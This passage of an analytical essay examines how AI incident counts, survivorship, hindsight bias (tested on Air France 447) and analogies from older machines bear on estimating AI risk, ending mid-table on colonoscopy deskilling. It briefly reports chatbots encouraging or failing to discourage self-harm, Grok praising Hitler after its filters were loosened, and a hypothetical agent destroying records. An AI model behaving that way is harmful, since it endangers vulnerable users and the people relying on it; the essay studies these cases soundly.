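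Without a careful investigation, Maroochy might have been recorded as another unreliable control system. It shows what someone with inside knowledge can do to a poorly protected network, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of how often such networks fail on their own. Accidents tend to rise with exposure, but the number of attacks also depends on how many people want to do harm and what they expect to gain, which can change quickly even if the machines do not.

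Counting accidents and attacks together can make accidents appear to rise when they are falling. Suppose an industry has 15 accidents and 5 attacks one year, and 12 accidents and 18 attacks the next. The total rises from 20 to 30, although accidents fall by a fifth. The machines have become more reliable but less secure, yet a reader who saw only the total would conclude that they had become less reliable.

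### Why AI incident counts rise

The two best-known collections of AI incidents have similar problems. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in articles they have read about incidents, and on human editors, who decide which incidents qualify. By 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated. Software collects clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to an incident) and unrelated stories.

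Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents, with the OECD monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference comes from how incidents are counted. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a month later, perhaps because of a lawsuit, can be counted as a second incident.

Neither collection is a representative sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, nearly all of them through English-language reports. It adds that accumulated incident data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Editors also have to decide what counts as an AI incident, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident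 Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats as a foundational and difficult question.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the companies whose systems appear most often, led by Tesla with 39 incidents and Facebook with 36, each about 6% of the total. Their systems might have been more dangerous than other companies', more widely used, or more interesting to journalists.

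According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. As with GAO's count of medical device recalls, the rise could reflect more harm per use, more use or more reporting.

A survey of businesses in the same report, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, gives a more mixed picture. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

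Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from danger for one type of harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. They searched both collections for matching entries in the United States, then estimated how many relevant conversations had taken place. Their figures allow a direct comparison between the raw counts and the estimates:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
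|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
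| Estimated share with a poor response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The OECD monitor had 85 matching entries over the two years, but many were duplicates or general stories about how chatbots behave. Only four individual cases remained after cleaning. Attention to deaths and lawsuits had produced entries.

On these estimates, total harm grew while each conversation became safer, so a regulator looking at the total and a user looking at the risk per conversation could reasonably draw opposite conclusions. The estimates are rough because they assume that the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, which OpenAI published for ChatGPT, is the same for every chatbot. The response rates also come from OpenAI, which measured them on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true share of poor responses may be much lower than 60% or 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and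 colleagues gave a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. They gave 10% to both rising, and the remaining 32% or so to no clear classification.

Producing even this took a good deal of guesswork, because AI companies rarely publish how much people use their systems and for what. New laws may not help. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports.

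AI incident counts also include deliberate wrongdoing. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes three example incidents from 2025, and two of them are frauds. In one, criminals used faked videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him. In the other, scammers built copies of a bankrupt American retailer's website. The third, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update loosened its filters, is much closer to an accident.

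All three belong in a discussion of the harm people suffer from AI, but an argument about accidents must exclude the frauds and any growth they add to the total. The frauds would also be hard to measure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce what they attempt and failed attacks go unreported.

### Industries that lived to become safe

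Selection can favour the optimists too. Schneier and Ottenheimer's main examples of industries that learned from accidents are aviation and steam boilers, and both lasted long enough to become safe. The hydrogen passenger airship business ended before it could, when the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to check fit, exposing customers and staff to radiation, and the machines disappeared as regulators turned against them. Writers who want to reassure people about AI have little reason to mention either example, although Wooldridge cites the Hindenburg as a warning.

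Suppose people introduce 20 hazardous technologies. Eight become safe, and people abandon the other 12 because they are too dangerous. Someone who later looks only at the technologies still in use will find that all 8 became safe, and may conclude that industries nearly always learn to make such technologies safe, although only 40% of the original 20 became safe. To estimate the true proportion, a researcher would have to list the hazardous technologies that existed before anyone knew how they would turn out.

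An optimist could fairly count giving up a dangerous technology as a kind of success, as when the public stopped flying in hydrogen airships. But this supports a different conclusion from the one about aviation. It gives hope that people will abandon AI systems that prove too dangerous, provided they notice in time and are still able to do so, though it gives no reason to expect the systems themselves to become safe.

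### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

The most extreme case of a missing record is a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no one is left to look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. They focus on natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose risk scientists estimate from how often they have happened on Earth.

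Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the probability that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. In their example P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no catastrophe, and everyone lives. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and 50 of those have a catastrophe in their past, which is 1 in 11. The true probability was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. In general the ratio between the two is

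(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence at all.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence of humanity's survival. If catastrophes were frequent and usually fatal, we would probably not have lasted this long, so our survival is evidence that they are rare. This evidence offsets the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

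Thomas compares the problem with a study of centenarians. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is weak evidence for the diet, since the researcher would have found some centenarians whatever they ate. If the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks it is a mistake to assume that humanity's survival must be like the first study, in which survivors were guaranteed.

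Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived, and that each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. Once they take survival as given, finding only one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. They would get the same ratio from seeing one head in 11 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. The danger of each eruption cancels out because, once the number of eruptions is fixed, the chance of surviving them does not depend on how probable they were.

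The dispute is over whether people may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian can clearly count Earth's survival as evidence, and Thomas sees no relevant fact that the Martian has and an Earthling lacks. This argument seems right, but it relies on an assumption that Thomas expects to be controversial. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and some theories of how to reason from one's own existence make the answer depend on that number.

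Little of this helps someone who argues that advanced AI is safe because no machine has yet destroyed humanity. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, that record is no evidence of safety. If Thomas is right, it is evidence like any other clean record, and its strength depends on exposure. Ten years without such a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability as high as 26%. Older machines' decades of service cannot be added to those ten years, because a radiation machine or a pipeline controller could not have caused human extinction.

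## How hindsight distorts accident explanations, tested on Air France 447

Even when an accident passes all these filters, readers know the aircraft crashed before they read about the first alarm, and that can lead them into two errors. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, and *outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. Suppose a patient dies in an operation that kills 8% of patients. Someone who now feels the death was always likely shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts the 8% but still thinks less of the surgeon because the patient died shows outcome bias.

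### How strongly the ending colours judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as true, so three of the four read something false. Among English-speaking students, the average probability of a British victory was 34% in the group told nothing and 57% in the group told that the British had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the test on four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised its average probability in all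 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

The first experiment doesn't by itself prove that anyone made a mistake, because a student who hears that the Gurkhas won could reasonably conclude that they had been stronger than they looked. The other two experiments address this objection. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, then asked 94 others to guess what students without that knowledge had answered. Knowing an outcome still raised the estimates, by 9.2 points in one experiment and 8.7 in the other. Neither figure was significantly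 smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to ignore the outcome had little effect.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original study and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, repeated the study's second experiment with 890 people. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original study replicates poorly.

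Even the original effect, 11 points, was moderate. *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates it by saying that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. Only about 2% of the students who learned an outcome called it certain. Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio. On average, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If that figure held for accident reports, a reader who felt afterwards that a crash had been 20% likely should halve the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. This correction is worth making, but it doesn't justify dismissing an inquiry's findings as hindsight.

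To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds in advance, so that the result gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. In the first of their five studies, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients died from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9% and the same in the rest. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision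 Quality*, repeated the study with 692 people and found the effect again.

Experts show this bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

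Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes fair. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often does not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad outcome is a reasonable first clue to a bad decision. The clue becomes less useful as the judge learns more about the situation at the time. After a major air accident, once investigators have recovered the flight recorders and spent years on analysis, they can reconstruct much of what the pilots saw and heard, so they have less justification for relying on the outcome.

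### The loss of Air France 447

The fullest account of the accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Shortly after 2:00 universal time, the captain left for a rest break, and two co-pilots flew on into a belt of storms near the equator.

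At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls switched to a backup mode that does not prevent a stall. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.)

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up instead, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to go back down. He eased the nose down, but not enough to stop climbing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airspeed on the left-hand display was correct again by 2:10:36. At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice before, came on again. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept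 pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned less than a minute after the warning resumed, when the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

The BEA also simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs. For about the first 50 seconds, after which the model was no longer valid, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but stayed at roughly the same altitude.

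The details that BEA reconstructed make it less obvious than it seems in hindsight that any competent pilot would have pushed the nose down. None of the messages on the pilots' screen identified the airspeed readings as the problem. The flight director, a pair of guide bars on the main display, vanished and reappeared several times, and at times directed the pilot to pull up. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the 2:10:51 stall warning. The stall warning then stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle readings as invalid below that speed. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore set the stall warning off again. At least twice, the co-pilot reacted to its return by pulling up, and it stopped.

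### Two accident models in one report

Which of these details an investigator counts as causes depends partly on their *accident model*, a working idea of how accidents happen. An investigator who thinks of accidents as chains of events works back from the crash, looking for the step that someone should have done differently, and often stops at the last person to touch the controls. An investigator who thinks of accidents as failures of protection asks what was supposed to prevent this one, which leads to designers, trainers and regulators.

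Both models appear in the BEA's report. The synopsis presents the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the loss of consistent airspeed readings, and the other five are all things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The work on human factors starts from the premise that any accident reveals a failure in the "provisions" meant to keep a flight safe, including cockpit design, procedures and training. For each stage of the flight, the investigators compared what a crew was expected to do with what happened. This led them to the guide bars and the alarm that stopped. Their 41 recommendations cover areas including certification, simulators, cockpit design and airline oversight.

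The two accounts are compatible, but a writer who has read only the synopsis will attribute the accident to bad piloting, while one who has read only the later chapters might attribute it to bad design.

Switching models does not remove hindsight bias. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper compares safety reviewers who try to eliminate the causes of past errors with those who study the constraints people work under. The first group has to reconstruct the past accurately, which hindsight makes difficult. The second has to judge how noticeable information was at the time, and reviewers who know which information mattered will tend to overestimate this. The commentary still favors the second approach, but acknowledges that it is fallible.

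### Thirteen crews who recovered

The usual explanation for Air France 447 is that automation had left the crew unable to fly by hand. BEA's findings give this some support. Pilots got no practice in flying manually at high altitude, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. But a reader who knows about the crash will think these facts important whether or not they caused it, much as Fischhoff's students thought the British officers' caution important.

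Trying to forget the ending barely helps, so it is better to look at cases that ended differently. A *near miss* is an event that began like an accident but ended without serious harm. Near misses can serve as controls, as the harmless shutdowns of the Therac-20 did for the Therac-25.

For comparison, section 1.16.2 of BEA's report covers 13 other events in which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The data came from Air France and Qatar Airways (four events each), TAM and Air Caraïbes Atlantique (two each), and Northwest (one). Every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly safely.

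| | The 13 comparison events | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected | All 13 | Yes |
| Crew applied the required procedure | No sign of it in any | No |
| Crew identified the problem | 9 did, 4 did not | Noticed the loss of speeds but did not connect it with the procedure |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 of 13 | Yes |
| Loss of valid airspeed | Up to 3 minutes 20 seconds | About half a minute on the left-hand display |
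| Unplanned change of height | Within about 1,000 feet | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell |
| Left the flight envelope | None | Yes, within a minute |

The Air France 447 crew never applied a procedure whose first steps pilots are supposed to know by heart, and retellings of the accident often dwell on this omission. BEA found no evidence, in the recordings or the crews' own accounts, that any of the 13 crews who recovered had applied it either. The omission was as common among them as in the crew that crashed, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not by itself distinguish the accident from the recoveries.

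Not following the procedure may still have been one of the causes. The procedure called for the pilots to switch off the guide bars and set the nose at a fixed angle, which could well have saved the aircraft. Similarly, not wearing a seat belt can explain why a driver died, even though most people who drive without one arrive safely. The 13 events cannot show how much protection the procedure gives, because no crew seems to have tried it.

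The pilots' control inputs are a better candidate. In the comparison events, the pilots mostly held the cruise pitch or descended slightly, and only one of the stall warnings followed a distinct control input. On Air France 447, the co-pilot pulled up hard and kept pulling.

But even the hard pull was not unique. In November 2003 ice blocked at least two of the probes on a TAM A330 at about 36,000 feet. BEA left this event out of the 13 because it had no crew report, but describes it separately. When the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times. Over four minutes the forces on board varied between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, enough to lift unbelted people out of their seats. The aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet, and the crew recovered.

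The TAM pilots reacted to each stall warning by pushing the nose down firmly. On Air France 447 the nose-up inputs continued, and BEA found this persistence hardest to explain. It considers the first pull fairly easy to understand as a reaction to surprise. For the later inputs it offers several possible explanations, none of them established, including that the co-pilot was absorbed in levelling the wings or was half-consciously carrying out an earlier plan to climb above the clouds.

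The comparison weakens the strong version of the usual explanation, that automation has left airline pilots in general unable to fly by hand. If that were true, more of these events should have ended badly. All 13 crews unexpectedly lost the autopilot at high altitude and in turbulence, and all 13 kept control. The comparison is still consistent with a more limited claim, that automation leaves a minority of crews unable to cope with a sudden handover. BEA gives some reason to take that claim seriously. Other crews had also tended to treat stall warnings in such events as spurious, and BEA concluded that a future crew might well repeat Air France 447's lack of reaction to the first stall warning.

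### How often such an event ends in a crash

Counting the accident, 1 of the 14 events that investigators studied closely ended in the loss of the aircraft, or about 7%. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that BEA had incomplete data on some 40 other events. Presumably all of these ended safely, since an airliner crash would have left a much fuller record. Including them lowers the rate to about 1 in 54, a little under 2%.

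These percentages are much less certain than they look. One loss in 14 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate from about 0.2% to 34%. It is also debatable whether the crash belongs in the count, because BEA looked for comparison events in response to it, so it was bound to be in the sample. Leaving it out gives 13 recoveries and no losses, which is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 21%. (At a loss rate of 20.6%, the chance of 13 recoveries in a row is 0.794^13, or 5%.) If the 40 other events were all recoveries, that limit would fall to about 5.5%.

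Thirteen recoveries are therefore weak reassurance, and the aviation industry seems to have been too reassured by recoveries like these. BEA reports that Air France, Airbus and the authorities exchanged much technical information about iced probes before the accident. They regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. The good outcomes distracted them from the fact that crews were not using the procedure. This looks like a case of outcome bias in which people approved of a poor safeguard because nothing had gone wrong yet.

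The sample is also not random, because BEA studied only events for which it had crew reports and recordings, and left out several others. Investigators learn of every crash but may never hear of an uneventful recovery, so the true loss rate is probably below 1 in 14. Some of the recordings also held only one of the three airspeed readings, and some did not include the stall warning.

BEA describes the 13 events as relatively short, but that does not readily explain why they ended well, because the readings on Air France 447 were not wrong for especially long either. The stall lasted far longer than the fault that led to it. More seriously, the comparison does not report how many of the events took place at night or with the captain out of the cockpit, so it cannot rule out that these circumstances mattered.

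All of these rates are also per icing event, so they don't measure the danger per flight. Aircraft cross the equatorial storm belt thousands of times a year without incident.

Anyone who cites Air France 447 as evidence that people cannot take over from an AI system in an emergency is making a claim about how often handovers fail. Testing that claim requires counting the successful handovers too, and in the closest comparison available they outnumber the failure by at least 13 to 1. That ratio offers limited reassurance, because 13 recoveries are too few to rule out a loss rate of one in five.

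### Warnings from before the crash

Another remedy for hindsight is to read what people wrote before they knew the outcome. On 1 December 2008, six months before the accident, Hugues Houang, the flight safety officer of Air Caraïbes Atlantique, wrote a memo about two icing events on the airline's A330s that August and September. FlightGlobal later described the memo. Houang detailed one event, in which the crew saw grossly wrong airspeeds for about two minutes, lost the autopilot, and got a burst of alarms and a stall warning. The airline met Airbus and stressed that the crew had struggled to apply the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which gave potentially contradictory advice about whether to believe a stall warning. Airbus engineers agreed to consider changing the checklist. The airline fitted improved probes to its four A330s without waiting for Airbus.

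Air France had written to its pilots that November about six similar events. It urged them to be vigilant in icing and turbulence at high altitude and to fly gently if they took manual control.

These documents contain no hindsight about the crash, but hindsight influenced which ones were chosen. People looked for earlier warnings because an aircraft had been lost, and such a search will usually find something. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls how his work was influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how hindsight led people to blame an American commander for missing signals that had been "buried in noise". Similarly, BEA found that the aviation authority received so many safety reports, of such uneven severity, that the important ones were hard to pick out.

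A warning is stronger evidence of danger when fewer similar warnings came to nothing. In an invented example, a fleet has 200 recognised hazards, two of which later cause crashes, and someone wrote a worried memo about each of those two beforehand. If there are also memos about 99 of the other 198 hazards, memos are only twice as common for the hazards that cause crashes, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If there are memos about only 9 of the 198, the ratio is 22. Investigators who look only into the two crashes will find the same two memos in either case, and each will look like a clear warning that was ignored.

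No such count exists for the Air Caraïbes memo, so its value as a prediction remains unknown. It does seem to have been more than routine noise. Two airlines had written about the same problem within weeks of each other, and one had spent money on it. Houang also described a specific sequence of failures, and much of it happened again on Air France 447. That match is harder to attribute to chance than a match with a general worry about icing would be.

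The events at Houang's airline least resemble Air France 447 in their stall warnings, which mattered most. Houang called those warnings "inappropriate" and credited the pilots with knowing how to react to them. On Air France 447, the warning at 2:10:51 was correct, and the crew may have ignored it because they thought it was false. A pilot who had studied the memo in early 2009 would have been better prepared for iced probes and a confusing checklist, but might also have been more likely to disbelieve the stall warning.

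## When an analogy carries evidence from an old system to AI

The match between Houang's memo and Air France 447 was close, but it could still have misled a pilot. AI systems resemble airliners and radiation machines far less closely than the memo matched the accident. Anyone who applies a lesson from those machines to AI is arguing by analogy, and philosophers of science have studied when to believe such arguments.

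### Source, target and the link between them

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. Such an argument compares a *source*, the system people already know about, with a *target*, the one they want to learn about. The source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too.

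In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse drew such arguments as a table with two columns. Reading across a row gives a similarity or a difference. Reading down a column gives the relations within one system, such as one feature causing another. An argument from the Therac-25 might look like this:

| | Therac-25 (source) | AI agent that manages a company's records (target) |
|---|---|---|
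| Similarity | Passed its tests and worked for years | Passed its tests and worked for months |
| Similarity | Nothing independent of the software could block a dangerous command | Nothing independent of the agent can block a dangerous command |
| Difference | A programmer wrote the code by hand | Training produced the behaviour |
| Outcome | A hidden fault killed patients | A hidden fault may destroy the records |

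The number of similarities between an old system and an AI system is a poor measure of how much evidence the analogy carries, because anyone can lengthen the list at will (both machines use electricity, both have screens, both come from companies) and most of the additions have no bearing on the outcome. The philosopher Thomas Reid nevertheless roughly counted similarities in 1785, when he argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share any other property.

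A closer match can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that something could live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life.

Hesse therefore required a causal relation between the properties of the source, and no evidence that an essential part of that relation was missing from the target. In 2010 Bartha loosened this to require a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, which need not be causal, and no known difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he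 knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. He still called for a test ("Let the experiment be made") rather than treating the list as proof.

The Therac-25 meets the first condition unusually well because it can be compared with the Therac-20. The mechanism requires a fault that testing missed, a command that can do harm, and no independent safeguard to stop it. These features are not specific to radiotherapy, so the lesson about missing interlocks applies to the agent that manages a company's records, though it looks nothing like a radiation machine. An AI program that plans radiotherapy resembles the Therac-25 in its hospital setting, patients and doses, but the lesson does not apply to it if a separate monitor cuts off any excessive beam.

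The philosopher John Norton doubts that general conditions like these are useful. He thinks each good analogy depends on a particular fact that is true of both systems, and that this fact is what needs checking. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from spots of light because sunlight casts shadows there just as it does on Earth. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists but objects that the shared fact is often what people are trying to find out. This is usually the case with AI, where people dispute whether the old mechanism operates at all.

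Bartha claims only that an analogy meeting his conditions makes its conclusion worth investigating. He attaches no probability to that conclusion, so estimating risk from the analogy requires additional methods.

### A model of transfer, and its ceiling

Suppose accident reports suggest a mechanism, for instance that a clean record leads engineers to drop independent safeguards. Four numbers then determine how much it should add to an estimate of some harm from AI:

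- *m* is the probability that the mechanism is real in older systems, and not an illusion due to selection or hindsight.
- *t* is the probability that it transfers to the AI system, if it is real.
- *r1* is the risk of the harm if the mechanism transfers.
- *r0* is the risk otherwise.

The overall risk is

m[t × r1 + (1 − t) × r0] + (1 − m) × r0

which simplifies to r0 + m × t × (r1 − r0). Because m and t multiply each other, a low value of either one limits what the other can do. With invented figures of 30% for r1 and 2% for r0, the results are:

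| m | t | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 13.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 24.2% |

Raising m from 0.5 to 0.99 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, which is a lot to expect from accident reports, and adds less than three percentage points to the risk. Evidence for transfer with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 would add as much by raising t from 20% to about 40% while m stayed at 0.5. If further old cases leave t at 20%, they cannot raise the risk above 7.6%, however many there are.

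The weight of reassuring history is also limited by how likely its lessons are to transfer to AI. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 1% if AI developers learn from accidents as airlines did, and 10% if they don't. If there is a 20% chance that this kind of learning transfers, even complete certainty about why flying became safe lowers the estimate only to 8.2%, and another decade of safe flying would not lower it further.

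The model is crude, since a mechanism may carry over in a weakened form and nobody has a good way to measure t. But it separates two questions that writers on both sides tend to conflate: whether the historical account is accurate and whether it applies to AI.

### Evidence about black holes from a tank of fluid

Physicists have argued over a purer version of the problem, which is whether an experiment on a fluid should make anyone more confident that real black holes radiate. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation, far too faint to detect against the background of space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying fluids that flow faster than sound. Sound cannot escape from them, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, and the equations for the two cases match. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in such a system,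 made from an ultracold form of matter.

In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) argue that a successful laboratory experiment should raise confidence in the prediction for black holes if both systems depend on the same uncertain assumption. Matching equations alone provide no such support. Here, the shared assumption is that physics at extremely high frequencies makes little difference to the radiation. Success in the laboratory makes this assumption more probable, which makes the prediction for black holes more probable.

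They also prove that this support runs out. Let x be the initial probability of the shared assumption, and let p1 and p0 be the probabilities of the claim about the target if the assumption is true and if it is false. However many different laboratory systems give the right result, the probability of the claim cannot rise by more than

(1 − x) × (p1 − p0)

This formula also gives the transfer model's ceiling. If the shared assumption is that the mechanism is real in older systems, x is 0.5, p1 is 7.6% and p0 is 2%, so the largest possible gain is 2.8 percentage points, from 4.8% to 7.6%. For the values that Dardashti and colleagues plotted, three or four successful experiments produced nearly all the possible gain when the assumption was more likely true than not. They also show that, under the same condition, we learn less about the target from an experiment on a system whose behaviour is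 already well understood. Likewise, another accident of a familiar kind should add less evidence than one that surprised the engineers.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that using these experiments as evidence about black holes begs the question. A laboratory experiment can confirm that anything which fits the standard model of a black hole will radiate, but an experiment on a fluid provides no evidence about whether real black holes fit that model.

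The two sides disagree about t. If t is zero, p1 equals p0 and the gain is zero. Dardashti and colleagues start with t above zero because theoretical calculations suggest that the two systems share the crucial assumption. Crowther and colleagues reply that those calculations rest on a premise that ordinary experiments count against. Neither side claims that experiments on the fluid could settle whether it is a good stand-in. *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (2021) holds more generally that to establish that one type of system can stand in for another, researchers would have to experiment on both in the same setting.

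People can directly test AI systems that are already in use, which they can't do with black holes, so medicine is a better guide here than astrophysics. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on animals and then people showed that it did, and after those tests the curled tails hardly mattered as evidence.

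### Automation and lost skill: a transfer that researchers checked

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode the skills of the operators it relies on. They get little practice because the machine does the routine work, but they must take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than before. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and others have since applied the idea to pilots.

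In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. A trial at these centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

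| Unaided colonoscopies | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Average adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
| Share of women | 62.0% | 54.6% |

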